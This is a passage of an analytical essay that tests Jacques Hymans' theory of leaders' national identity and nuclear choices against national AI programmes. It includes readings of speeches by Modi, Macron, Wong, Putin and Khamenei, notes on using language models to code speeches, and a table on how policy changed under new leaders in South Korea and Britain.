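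A leader can also undo most AI commitments fairly easily. The government can sell its shares in a company or rent out a data centre. Even xAI, an American developer, now rents computing capacity to its competitor Anthropic, as Leicht points out. Staying at the frontier takes a new decision with every budget, because a model that leads this year may be ordinary the next, whereas a country that built a bomb in 1960 still had a nuclear weapon in 1970. Hymans describes the decision to build the bomb as a single leap, but a frontier AI programme is more like a series of leaps, with a chance to stop before each one.

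AI programmes gather some of the bureaucratic momentum that Hymans saw in nuclear ones. South Korea is keeping its older model project, partly because abandoning it could harm the skills and companies built around it, although experts warn of duplicated spending. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel.

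Hymans' theory also requires a leader with a fair degree of control, and few heads of government have that much control over AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful military purpose. The company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the two sides went to court, with conflicting rulings so far. In June, though, Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models with a single order. It seems easier for a president to stop an AI company than to make it build what he wants.

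Most other leaders also depend on foreign chips. Cohere's chief executive says his company has no external dependencies "other than chips", but chips are a major dependency. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) report in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, that Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant in Patagonia. A middle power could hardly build a chip industry in secret, so Washington has something close to a veto over its AI plans.

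Wang (2025), however, suggests in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* that once a country's elites agree that AI is vital, decisions about it are often made outside the ordinary routines of government. This would give the leader more of the freedom that nuclear secrecy once did. This argument seems most plausible where the government already directs industry, and least plausible where a cabinet, a parliament and several companies all have to agree.

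### Many programmes and few leaps

Only 16 countries had a leader who pursued the bomb in the years that Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied, whereas national AI programmes are already common and vary widely in size. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists efforts in the United States, China, the European Union, France, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea. France has €109 billion of investment commitments, while *Sovereign AI* (2025) puts India's national AI mission at about US$1.14 billion.

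A theory about an unusual kind of leader can't explain why so many governments launch AI drives. If Hymans measured forty leaders, his five clear oppositional nationalists were one in eight. Song and colleagues count 32 countries that host data centres built for AI. If the same share of those countries' leaders were oppositional nationalists, four countries would have one, and the other 28 would need another explanation. The true share could be higher or lower, since Hymans' leaders came from just four countries.

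Attempts at the frontier are rare enough to fit Hymans's theory, but it isn't clear that heads of government decided on them. In the United States, private companies reached the frontier by following their own plans and raising their own money. Companies also build China's leading models, though with heavy state support. An American president who took over the work and directed it against a rival would be making the kind of decision Hymans studied, whereas encouraging companies to carry on is much more ordinary.

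### Autonomy and the leap

Most AI programmes resemble the search for technological autonomy rather than the decision to build the bomb. Hymans expects every proud leader to seek autonomy, but expects only those who are also afraid to seek the bomb. National models, public computing centres and subsidies for local companies are the counterparts of Argentina's reactors and enrichment plant. They let a country do more for itself, they pose little threat to others, and a government can expand them gradually. Finding proud leaders behind all of them would therefore tell us little about the combination of fear and pride.

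Wang borrows a similar distinction from the political scientists Linda Weiss and Elizabeth Thurbon, between governments that want technological autonomy so that their companies can compete and those that want technological superiority for military advantage. Wang studied the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and concluded that governments invest more in AI when their elites see a sharper rivalry. That fits the fear in Hymans' theory, but it leaves out pride and concerns views that a whole elite shares. Wang also chose four countries that had all strengthened the state in response to AI competition, so the study has no country that responded differently for comparison.

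AI offers a proud leader some satisfactions that nuclear technology didn't. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces the interest in national models in South Korea and Taiwan to the way foreign models answered politically charged questions. Other countries want to keep their languages from disappearing. A fairly small model can serve either purpose, and it can express national identity every day in schools and government offices. Because such a model is a cheap way to satisfy national pride, fewer leaders may feel they need anything bolder.

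A state-led race to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, is one of two AI decisions that would closely resemble the decision to build the bomb. Its benefits are unknowable, and rivals might react violently. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter countries from seeking dominance this way by threatening attacks on their AI infrastructure. To go ahead anyway, a leader would have to be very afraid of losing the race but also very confident of surviving it.

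The other is a break with foreign suppliers that requires large sacrifices. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, calls sovereignty "weak" when a country lets trusted allies control part of its data, computing power, talent and energy, and "strong" when all of these are domestic. A leader who insisted on strong sovereignty before the country could make good chips would be accepting worse AI for years. Song and colleagues think full self-sufficiency is too slow and expensive for any country and impossible for most. A leader who weighed the gains and losses would therefore decide against it, but a proud leader might value standing alone for its own sake.

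Some of the largest projects, by contrast, depend on foreign technology. Stargate UAE, a US$20 billion project, is supposed to give the Emirates a sovereign capability, but it runs entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure, according to Fortune (2025). South Korea's plan is harder to classify because it is bolder than a national model for local industry but would begin with a very large order from Nvidia.

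### Predictions for each type of leader

Hymans did not write about AI, so the predictions below are inferences from his nuclear theory. They assume that the feared rival is not the country that supplies the chips and models. A "frontier attempt" here means a state-led push for strategic advantage over other countries.

| Type of leader (all predictions are inference) | Attempt the frontier? | Build national computing capacity? | Accept international limits? | Rely on an American or Chinese provider? |
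|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Probably, if the country has the means | Probably | Probably not, unless signing brings technology | For now, while building a replacement |
| Oppositional subaltern | Probably not | Probably only with the provider's help | Probably, if the protecting power does | Probably, with constant requests for firmer promises |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Probably not | Probably | Only if they bind every country equally | As little as possible |
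| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Probably not | Only where it saves money | Probably | Yes, wherever the terms are good |

The least certain prediction is that sportsmanlike nationalists will not attempt to build frontier AI. Hymans thinks they refuse the bomb because it would provoke rivals they don't fear. But a frontier model can also be used to cure diseases, earn money and win prestige, and a leader who saw it mainly as a way to do those things might go ahead without misgivings. Hatz cites work by Barnhart that compares AI competition with the space race, in which prestige was a strong motive. If frontier AI is more like a moon landing than a weapon, pride alone could be enough to make a leader pursue it. The definition of a frontier attempt therefore has to include its purpose, which researchers would have to establish from what leaders said and did at the time.

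Proud leaders may resist limits on AI even more than they resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a footnote to *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, Hymans observes that countries felt the treaty's unequal rules most strongly when nuclear energy seemed the key to the future. AI has that reputation now. Some of the proposals Hatz reviews would let a club of advanced countries share the benefits of AI while limiting outsiders' access to chips, the kind of division that sportsmanlike nationalists dislike. AI has no comparable treaty yet, so the nearest evidence is the conditions that suppliers set. Song and colleagues report that the Emirates accepted American export controls and limits on work with China in return for advanced computing power.

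The last column doesn't carry over neatly to AI either. A superpower's nuclear guarantee covers an emergency that may never come, whereas hospitals and ministries use a provider's models every day. The closest equivalent may be an arrangement Leicht recommends, in which a country hosts data centres for an American developer and gets a contract for the same access as American customers. An oppositional subaltern would probably find this very attractive but never fully trust it.

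### When the supplier is the rival

A leader who feared the Soviet Union did not usually have to buy nuclear technology from Moscow, but a leader launching an AI drive may fear the same country that makes the chips and models the drive needs. In that case, the predictions depend on which country the leader treats as the key comparison other. These points are also inferences.

| Whom the leader fears | Oppositional nationalist | Oppositional subaltern |
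|---|---|---|
| China, while buying American AI | Uses American AI for now and builds a national replacement | Moves closer to the United States |
| The United States, while buying American AI | Tries to break with American suppliers, even at high cost | Looks for another protector or avoids giving offence |
| A neighbour that also buys American AI | Seeks better access and a national model at the same time | Asks Washington for better access than the neighbour has |

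The first row resembles Mao's China, which took Soviet help while working on its own bomb. Hymans adds that such help can speed up the national programme, so heavy buying from America doesn't prove that a leader has given up on independence. The second row is much harder for a leader to act on, because breaking with the supplier would leave the country weaker against it until a replacement was built. Chinese open models might fill the gap, since a government can run its own copy without asking anyone. But Chatham House warns that relying on such models can still be a form of dependence, and a country that fears both America and China would be replacing dependence on one with dependence on the other.

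Leicht guesses that the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members of an allied frontier project. He doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably take part, given their relations with Washington and their need for security guarantees. In Hymans' terms, leaders who fear a power near home have reason to stay close to the American supplier. But any leader who needed American troops might do the same, so a structural explanation fits the pattern just as well.

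In Hymans' theory, leaders bring their fears into office, so someone who began to worry about the United States in June 2026 is not oppositional in his sense. The American order that month frightened many European officials, and France's official council on AI described it as the "kill switch" becoming real. Washington lifted the restrictions within weeks. If such worries produced new programmes whoever was in charge, and these shrank as the worries faded, the order would explain the programmes. Hymans' theory would gain support if the only leaders who continued their programmes were those who already saw the United States as an adversary before the order.

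Researchers would need to identify the key comparison other from speeches made before the decision. Otherwise they could always choose a country that fits the decision, for example by concluding that a leader who kept buying American chips feared China, or that one who stopped feared America.

### What would count against the theory

The clearest evidence against the comparison with the bomb would be if several leaders tried to reach the AI frontier without fearing a rival. One such leader wouldn't be enough, because Hymans speaks of probabilities and allows for rare exceptions under an overwhelming threat. But if leaders who saw other countries as friendly competitors made most of the attempts, fear would not be necessary for a leap in AI.

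The theory would also be weakened if fearful, proud leaders of capable countries did not attempt an AI drive, provided they controlled their governments and dealt regularly with the rival. But it is hard to decide which countries are capable. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and Leicht believes that no middle power could fund a frontier project alone. If only two countries are capable, there are almost no cases to test, and a defender of the theory could excuse every other leader who held back. Breaks with foreign suppliers are a better test, because the leader of a smaller country can at least attempt one.

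A joint project would make frontier AI affordable to more countries, but it would not suit proud leaders who prefer to act alone. Leicht's plan would make governments commit most of their money and talent in advance so that they couldn't easily leave. Leaders who don't mind sharing control might be the most able to accept those terms. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* proposes that middle powers first pool their strong positions in the AI supply chain and bargain for access, which would suit such leaders even better. If a coalition under leaders like these did reach the frontier, its cooperation would have disproved the idea that only fear and pride together produce a leap.

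How leaders reach the decision is also evidence. South Korea's science ministry asked the companies in its national model project what competing at the frontier would require, and considered whether to aim for a middle-ranking model or one that could compete with the best. It plans to choose a developer by competitive tender. This looks like ordinary industrial policy rather than the hasty decision Hymans expects of an oppositional nationalist.

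The theory could also fail at the lower level of ambition. If leaders who accept an inferior place for their country build national models and computing centres as eagerly as proud ones do, pride isn't needed to explain the search for autonomy. Dependence on foreign suppliers would probably explain it better.

A fair test would compare rates across many leaders. Suppose 20 leaders had the means to try to reach the AI frontier or break with their suppliers, and five of them were oppositional nationalists. If four of those five did either, and only one of the other 15 did, Hymans would have a strong case. If two of the five and six of the 15 did, the rate would be 40 percent in both groups, and knowing a leader's type would not help predict the decision.

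## What heads of government say about AI and their nation

Testing Hymans' theory on AI requires knowing which leaders are oppositional nationalists, but no published study appears to have used his method to classify heads of government on AI. Leaders talk about AI a great deal, though, so anyone can apply his two dimensions to what they say. The placements of five leaders below are illustrative readings of public remarks. They do not follow Hymans' rules for counting words and are not findings about anyone's psychology.

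The five leaders are Narendra Modi of India, Emmanuel Macron of France, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, Vladimir Putin of Russia and Ali Khamenei of Iran. Khamenei was not a head of government in the usual sense, but as supreme leader he outranked Iran's president, so his views mattered most. Fortune (2026) reports that the opening attacks of the American and Israeli war on Iran killed him on 28 February 2026, and that Iran's Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The other four were still in office in 2026.

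The readings of Modi and Wong are based on full official texts. Those of Macron, Putin and Khamenei are based on remarks that journalists and translators selected, usually because they were striking. This difference in sources can affect the interpretation. MLex (2026), a news service, quotes Wong as saying that Singapore "will not seek to compete in building the largest frontier AI models". In the official AI section of the same budget speech, he says that Singapore's advantage does not lie in building them. That is a judgement about where the country is strong, whereas MLex's wording is a promise to stay out of a competition.

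### Modi's summit speech, passage by passage

Modi addressed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, and his office published the English text on its website, PMIndia (2026). The table divides the speech into 13 passages, in order, with two judgements on each. The "India and others" column records whether Modi places India in a wider community with other countries or sets it against them. The last column records whether he ranks India high or low. A dash means the passage gives no evidence.

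| | What Modi said | India and others | India's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | India has a sixth of humanity, the most young people and the biggest pool of tech talent | – | High |
| 2 | The whole Global South can be proud that India is hosting the summit | Shared | High |
| 3 | Fire, writing and wireless changed human history before anyone saw how much | Shared | – |
| 4 | AI is another such change and, like nuclear power, can destroy or help | Shared | – |
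| 5 | AI should serve everyone's welfare and be open to all, especially in the Global South | Shared | – |
| 6 | We should give AI "the open sky" but keep the command in our own hands | Unclear | – |
| 7 | India offers the world a vision of AI that includes national sovereignty and rejects monopoly | Mixed | High |
| 8 | AI will create new kinds of work and raise the capacity of humanity | Shared | – |
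| 9 | Some countries and companies want to develop AI in secret, but India wants to share it | Mixed | High |
| 10 | The world needs common standards, such as labels on AI-made content | Shared | – |
| 11 | AI must be safe for children | – | – |
| 12 | Some people see fear in AI; India sees fortune, and three Indian companies have just launched models | – | High |
| 13 | India is building chips and data centres, and everyone should develop AI there for the world | Shared | High |

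Modi describes a shared community in seven passages, while two are mixed, one is unclear and none is plainly oppositional. He ranks India high in six passages and low in none. He names no rival, and comes closest when he mentions "some countries and companies", which probably means the United States and China and their leading developers. On an illustrative reading, he is a sportsmanlike nationalist towards the leading AI powers.

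Several of these judgements are open to dispute. In passage 6, "our own hands" could mean Indian hands or human ones. Modi probably means human ones, because he then compares AI with satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. Passage 12 would mislead anyone who searched the text for the word "fear", because Modi is talking about fear of a technology, which is not evidence of whether he fears another country.

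Passage 9 is the best evidence against the placement. In it, Modi contrasts India with countries that treat AI as a "strategic asset", which a reader could call "us against them". But he ends by asking everyone to develop AI as a common good.

A more sceptical reader could ignore passages 3, 4, 8 and 10, arguing that any summit host talks about humanity. Only three shared passages would then remain (2, 5 and 13), and in two of these Modi's community is mainly the Global South, which excludes rich countries. Alongside the objections to monopoly and secrecy, these passages start to make the speech look like a complaint by poor countries against rich ones. That reading isn't absurd, though it is harder to reconcile with the invitation in passage 13.

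Modi sounded different at home, which shows how much a single speech can leave out. In his Independence Day speech of 15 August 2025, he called on Indians to build their own operating systems, AI and cybersecurity. New Kerala's *I have trust in your capabilities* quotes him as saying "we should have everything of our own". Under Hymans' theory, a proud leader can want autonomy without fearing anyone, so the speech doesn't make Modi oppositional.

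A reading based only on speeches about AI could leave out the rival that matters most. This is a serious gap because Hymans expects the relationship that motivates a leader most strongly to govern policy. He thought Pakistan was decisive for Atal Behari Vajpayee, who led India from the same party as Modi. A summit on AI would be an odd place to discuss Pakistan, so Modi's silence is no evidence that he sees that country as a friendly competitor.

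India's AI programme, though limited, fits the classification of its leader as a sportsmanlike nationalist. Hymans would expect such a leader to seek the kind of technological autonomy that India is pursuing through its national AI mission and modest national models.

### Macron's comparison with the United States

Macron usually measures France against the United States. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he declared that France was in the race for AI, according to Dastin and Howcroft (2025), in *Macron promotes France's electric-powered AI*. He joked about "a good friend on the other side of the ocean", evidently President Trump, who tells people to drill for oil. Macron said France had no need to drill because AI companies could plug in to its clean electricity. This mix of competition for business and teasing is much like the rivalry between sports teams that Hymans had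 in mind.

The best sign of how Macron ranks France is his claim, quoted in Silicon UK's *Macron Shares Deepfakes As AI Summit Begins*, that the investments announced for France are "the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the American infrastructure project. France had €109 billion, or roughly US$113 billion according to DW, against Stargate's US$500 billion. The claim is fair when adjusted for population, since France's total comes to about US$1,700 per person and Stargate's to about US$1,500. But a race to build the best model depends on total computing power, so a country with a fifth of America's population needs to spend far more per person to keep up.

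Macron also cited the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral as proof that France can meet a deadline, according to Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*. As an illustration, these remarks could be read as those of a sportsmanlike nationalist towards the United States.

His later remarks point partly the other way. Science|Business reports that he told a Paris conference that November, "We have to stop being naïve," and urged public authorities and companies to support European AI. In Delhi in February 2026 he challenged what Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* calls "technological hegemony", though he also suggested that the summit's real name should be "AI together". If he had grown more suspicious of American suppliers, that would count against Hymans's assumption that such views are stable. But it is just as likely that he was adapting his message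 to his audience, which was investors in February 2025 and European buyers that November.

Macron's speeches are also difficult to interpret because "we" sometimes means France and sometimes Europe. In Paris he boasted that "we have the best ecosystem in Europe", where "we" can only mean the French. When he asks Europeans to buy European, he is speaking for a community of 27 countries, which Hymans' theory doesn't cover because it is about nations. A researcher would need to decide beforehand whether to count such passages.

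Much of the French programme depends on foreign money. Silicon UK puts the United Arab Emirates' contribution, for a one-gigawatt data centre, at €50 billion, nearly half of the €109 billion. The French state's own commitments can be much smaller, such as the €30 million fund Froman mentions for attracting leading academics to France. A sportsmanlike nationalist should want to rely on foreigners as little as possible. Foreign investors are less of a problem than foreign suppliers, because a data centre stays in France whoever paid for it, but the Emirati money still fits this type less well than Macron's words do.

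### Wong and ambition short of the frontier

Wong devoted part of his budget speech of 12 February 2026 to AI, and the government published that part as Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*. After discussing lost jobs, misinformation and bias, he told parliament that "fear cannot be Singapore's response". He did not present any foreign country as a threat. He described Google and Microsoft as welcome investors, among more than 60 companies with AI centres in Singapore.

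Wong was more worried elsewhere in the speech. Mothership's *PM Wong's Budget 2026 in summary* (2026) reports that he considered the American-led multilateral order to be over, and Bloomberg's *Singapore’s Wong Unveils Budget for ‘More Dangerous’ World* (2026) takes its title from another of his warnings. These remarks are the best evidence that he acts from fear. But he was describing a world that is less safe for small states, whereas Hymans' oppositional leader fears someone in particular. Wong hardly seems to have a key comparison other on AI, unless it is larger countries in general.

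It is less clear how he ranks Singapore. He listed the country's limits, including few natural resources, an ageing population and a tight labour market, and said its advantage lay in using AI well and quickly. A leader who thought Singapore was naturally inferior might say this. But he also claimed that companies could develop and test AI there "faster and more coherently than many larger countries", and ended by promising that Singapore would shape its own future. Overall, the text leans towards pride, so an illustrative reading would classify Wong as a sportsmanlike nationalist, though only narrowly.

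Wong's policies look more like those of a sportsmanlike subaltern, who relies on foreign providers wherever the terms are good. Singaporeans who take certain AI courses will get six months of free access to premium AI tools, and the chatbots he named in the speech, ChatGPT and Gemini, are both American. Companies will get a 400 percent tax deduction on AI spending, up to S$50,000 a year. Singapore has also built open-source models suited to its region, SEA-LION and MERaLiON, as its digital minister pointed out (Teo, 2026, *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*).

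Hindsight could change how a reader classifies Wong. Someone who already knew the policies could treat the passage on frontier models as the important one, call Wong a subaltern and report that the theory had correctly predicted Singapore's behaviour. With only the speech to go on, a reader would more likely call him a nationalist and report that the theory had partly failed. A structural explanation works without either label, because almost any prime minister of a city-state with little land or energy would leave the largest models to others.

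### Putin and the Western models

Putin gives the clearest signs of opposition, and his key comparison other is the West. At an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, he said that Western search engines and generative models sometimes "ignore and cancel Russian culture", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly*. He described an algorithm that worked only from English-language data and so treated Russian science, music and literature as if they did not exist. This counts as fear under Hymans' definition, which covers threats to self-respect as well as to life.

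By November 2025, Vladimir Putin was calling home-grown AI a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value sovereignty", according to Nuclear Engineering International. His reason, reported by the Russian state news agency TASS in *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*, was that language models can influence people's worldviews and eventually shape how entire countries think. In April 2026 he added that Russia could guarantee its security and defence only with its own models, and that it was "one of the few countries with unique expertise in this field", according to TASS. As an illustration, these remarks could class him as an oppositional nationalist towards the West.

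A few of his statements point the other way. He opened the 2023 speech by saying that humanity was beginning a new chapter, according to *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), a retelling by Meduza, a Russian news site in exile. In October 2025 he said in a greeting to an international conference of human rights ombudsmen that Russia was ready for "very active cooperation" with foreign partners on citizens' digital rights, according to Interfax's *AI development unlocks new opportunities for economic growth, while bearing serious risks* (2025). He could hardly have said anything else to that audience, so the greeting deserves less weight than the speeches in Moscow.

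The war on Iran may also have influenced Putin. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) suggests a connection between the use of AI in that war and his interest in the subject that April. The war might explain the timing of the April meeting and its emphasis on defence, but not the complaints he had been making since 2023.

Russia's results look modest. Putin promised more money for supercomputers in 2023, but in 2025 he was still calling for a national task force on Russian models, as Bryanski (2025) reports for Reuters. He also conceded that the government's existing AI centre lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). In July 2026 he signed a law that defines "large" foundation models as those with at least 1 billion parameters,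 according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). India's EKA-1 has 26 times as many and is not generally considered a frontier model. Regional officials in Tatarstan admit that Russia ranked 30th in a global index of AI maturity in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is one of the few countries with unique expertise.

### Khamenei's warning about an atomic agency for AI

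MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024) confirms news reports that Khamenei warned of a world body that would control AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes. MEMRI, an American institute that translates Middle Eastern media, took his words from a clip that his website posted on 27 August 2024. Khamenei said that Iran's departments already used AI, but that being an end-user was no advantage because others controlled the technology's "deep layers". If Iran failed to master these, he said, "tomorrow they might establish an IAEA-like body", and Iranians would have to ask permission to use AI for some purposes and would be refused it for others.

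Iran News Daily's *Leader Urges Iran's Breakthrough in AI Technologies* gives much the same account, but also paraphrases Khamenei as saying that power-seeking countries want such an agency in order to hold others back. He said "they" were already preparing for it. No such agency exists, but Khamenei didn't invent the idea, since some of the proposals that Hatz reviewed would let advanced countries restrict outsiders' access to chips.

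An illustrative reading places Khamenei as an oppositional nationalist towards the United States, though this warning alone doesn't make him one. Argentina's presidents also resented having to ask permission for nuclear technology, and Hymans considers them sportsmanlike. Khamenei differs from them in what he told the cabinet about the United States that same day: "Do not trust the enemy," according to ABC News' *Iran's supreme leader opens door to negotiations with United States*. He was also proud of his country, saying that Iran had once been known for carpets and oil and was now known for its science, military progress and regional power.

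Yet in the same remarks to the cabinet he said it was no contradiction to engage with the enemy in some places. Hymans allows for this, since an oppositional nationalist may cooperate for a while to get what the country needs. His ambition for AI was also smaller than his rhetoric suggests. In 2021 he asked only that Iran become one of the top ten countries in AI, according to Recorded Future (2025), a security company. We can't tell from the goal alone whether he meant it as a first step towards equality or accepted that several countries would always be ahead.

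Recorded Future says Khamenei's ambitions started a flurry of government work on AI. The Middle East Forum's *Could AI Bring Down the Islamic Republic?* notes that Iran inaugurated a National Artificial Intelligence Organization while Mohammad Mokhber was interim president in mid-2024. The August warning came later, so it can't have led to the inauguration, though Khamenei's earlier call in 2021 might have.

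### When chips and money are short

Russia and Iran have fear and pride but are not at or near the AI frontier, so these motives are not enough by themselves. Both countries have little AI computing power, and American sanctions make it hard for them to buy advanced chips. North Korea built a nuclear bomb while poor and isolated, but Leicht estimates that a frontier AI project would cost US$500 billion over four years, about as much as Iran's economy produces in a year.

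But Hymans' theory covers only the decision, so the question is whether Putin and Khamenei committed everything their countries could. In TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*, Putin at least announces a bold aim, asking for "globally competitive" models developed entirely in Russia. But a president risks very little by ordering world-class models without the chips to train them. Such an order is much weaker evidence of commitment than a secret bomb programme, which uses up scarce scientists and invites attack.

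The table sets each placement beside the behaviour that the theory would lead us to expect.

| Leader | Illustrative reading | Expected behaviour (inference) | Behaviour so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modi | Sportsmanlike nationalist | National models and computing, no frontier attempt | Fits |
| Macron | Sportsmanlike nationalist | National computing, with little reliance on foreigners | Fits in part; Emirati money pays for much of it |
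| Wong | Sportsmanlike nationalist, narrowly | National computing, with little reliance on foreigners | Fits in part; American companies are welcome |
| Putin | Oppositional nationalist | A frontier attempt if the means exist | Bold aim, but the means are missing |
| Khamenei | Oppositional nationalist | A frontier attempt if the means exist | Smaller aim, and the means were missing |

The match between the theory's predictions and what these governments have done is weaker than it looks. Hardly any government outside the United States and China is trying to build frontier AI, so it was easy to predict correctly that Modi would not. The theory makes a bold prediction for only two leaders, and neither of their countries can do what it predicts. All five governments have promoted AI at home, whether or not their leaders seem afraid of anyone, as we would expect if dependence on foreign technology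 were driving them all to do so.

None of the five leaders is classified as a subaltern, which is also suspicious. The result may be accurate for these five men, who were chosen for contrast and not at random. But a leader who believes the country is naturally inferior has good reason not to say so in public, especially at an AI summit, so speeches about AI probably make leaders look prouder of their countries than they are.

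### Writers, audiences and dates

Speechwriters shape some texts more than others. Wong's budget speech had to cover the work of several ministries, and much of it probably began as their drafts. Khamenei's remarks to his cabinet sound more like his own words. Some differences between the two texts therefore probably reflect who drafted them rather than what the leaders think.

The effect of the audience is easier to account for, because leaders speak to many audiences. If Modi sounds friendly at a summit and self-reliant on Independence Day, a researcher can compare each speech only with others given on the same kind of occasion. Statements leaders make when they have nothing to promote, such as John Gorton's early call for an Australian nuclear bomb, are better evidence of what they believe.

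The timing of these speeches is a bigger problem. Macron was announcing investments, Wong was presenting a budget, and Modi was showing off models that Indian companies had just launched. A leader who has already put money into AI will naturally describe the country as good at it. The theory is that pride leads to the policy, but the pride in these speeches may be a result of it. Statements made before the leader took office, or at least before the government had an AI programme to defend, would avoid this problem. They would have to be about the nation in general, since few politicians said much about AI before 2023.

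People reading these speeches today know about Putin's war in Ukraine and how Khamenei died. Readers who expect hostility will find it in ambiguous sentences. Replacing names and countries with neutral labels would help a little, but readers could still recognize Macron from his joke about drilling for oil.

### Could language models do the coding?

Language models can read thousands of speeches in many languages and apply the same written instructions to each, so researchers could use them to classify every head of government instead of five. But nobody seems to have tested whether models classify leaders correctly on Hymans' two dimensions.

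The nearest attempt is by Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), who measured how far German-speaking politicians come across as having two traits from psychology, agency (roughly, drive and assertiveness) and communion (warmth towards others). These resemble Hymans' status and solidarity but describe the politician, not the nation. According to *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which re-examines the study, they used parliamentary speeches, social media posts and broadcast interviews to compare programs that count words, small language models trained for the task, and large models that follow written instructions. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model given a few worked examples, scored highest. Birkenmaier and Lechner then used it alone to rate 15,000 randomly chosen sentences and look for connections between the traits and political ideology.

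They scored the programs by F1, a measure that rises when a program finds the right sentences and falls when it marks wrong ones. If human coders mark 100 sentences as proud and a program also marks 100, 80 of them the same, its F1 score is 0.8. A fifth of the sentences it marked are still wrong, and if it makes more mistakes with some parties than with others, the results can show a link with ideology that doesn't exist. *Making Uncertainty Visible* therefore questions the choice of a single model and favours "multiverse analysis", in which researchers repeat a study with every reasonable combination of choices and check whether the conclusion holds.

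Such lopsided mistakes do occur. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) had two advanced models answer questions that human experts normally answer for V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are. It concluded that the models seem to have political "attitudes" of their own that strongly affect their ratings. A model asked to judge whether a Russian or an Iranian leader sounds hostile might have a similar problem, since it could easily have absorbed a view of both countries from the news. Researchers who can choose among many models and instructions may also settle on whichever gives the answer they expected, and *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) sets out to quantify hidden risks of this sort.

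High agreement between a model and a human could arise largely by chance, because summit speeches are mostly friendly. Suppose each labels 90 percent of passages "shared community". If both assigned their labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 percent of passages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 91 percent would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For Hymans' theory, the agreement that matters is on the few hostile passages.

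A simple experiment could show whether a model's labels depend on the words or the speaker. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) already studies speaker attribution, using models that read posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. For national identity, a researcher could give a model Modi's passage on sovereignty and monopoly four times, attributed to Modi, Macron, Putin and nobody. If the model labelled it friendly from Macron and hostile from Putin, the labels would reflect the speaker's reputation. Human coders should take the same test, because the speaker's name might well sway them at least as much.

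## What changes when a new leader takes office

If leaders drive national AI policy, it should change when a new leader takes office. If structural causes drive it, countries in similar positions should act at about the same time after a common shock, whoever governs them. South Korea, Britain, Canada and Japan are useful test cases because all four have changed leaders since AI became a priority for governments, and they are in similar positions as American allies that depend on American-designed chips.

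Spending on AI has been rising almost everywhere, so the rise under a new leader has to be compared with the rise in a similar country that kept its leader. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If spending goes from 100 to 160 in the first country and from 100 to 150 in the second, only a rise of 10 is attributed to the new leader. France and India can serve as rough comparisons. Emmanuel Macron took office in 2017 and Narendra Modi in 2014, and both launched their largest AI programmes many years later, so AI spending can surge without a new leader.

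It also matters whether the governing party changed. Opposition parties took power in Britain in 2024 and in South Korea in 2025, so any break in policy there could be due to the new party rather than the new leader. Canada and Japan replaced their leaders within the same party, and so did Britain in July 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer.

Hymans' theory predicts a break in policy only if the new leader thinks of the nation differently from the previous one. Unless both leaders are classified by how they think of the nation, an unchanged policy could mean that leaders don't matter or that both were of the same type. Comparing policy before and after the change of leader can therefore show whether leaders matter, but not whether fear and pride explain why.

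### Nine leaders on the same measures

The amounts in the table are promises unless marked otherwise. They cover different periods and purposes, so comparing leaders with their predecessors is safer than comparing them with leaders of other countries.

| Leader and date of taking office | Stated goal | Public money | Control over models and computing | Main foreign partners | Time from taking office to decision |
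|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea, May 2022 | One of the world's top three AI powers by 2027 | Computing centre of up to 2 trillion won, shared with private investors | Domestic computing planned | American chip companies | 28 months |
| Lee Jae-myung, South Korea, June 2025 | Top three; 95% of leading models' performance, then a frontier model | 4.7 trillion won proposed for the frontier; 768 advanced chips supplied to model builders in early 2026 | Korean models on mostly foreign chips | Nvidia | Under 1 month for the model competition, about 16 for the frontier plan |
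| Rishi Sunak, Britain, October 2022 | Leadership in AI, with an emphasis on safety | About £1.6 billion promised, £300 million of it funded | Public supercomputers | Governments and companies at the 2023 safety summit | Under 5 months |
| Keir Starmer, Britain, July 2024 | Twenty times more public computing by 2030 | Up to £2 billion for computing and £500 million for British AI companies | Public computing and stakes in companies | American companies and investors | 1 month to cut, 6 to adopt a new plan |
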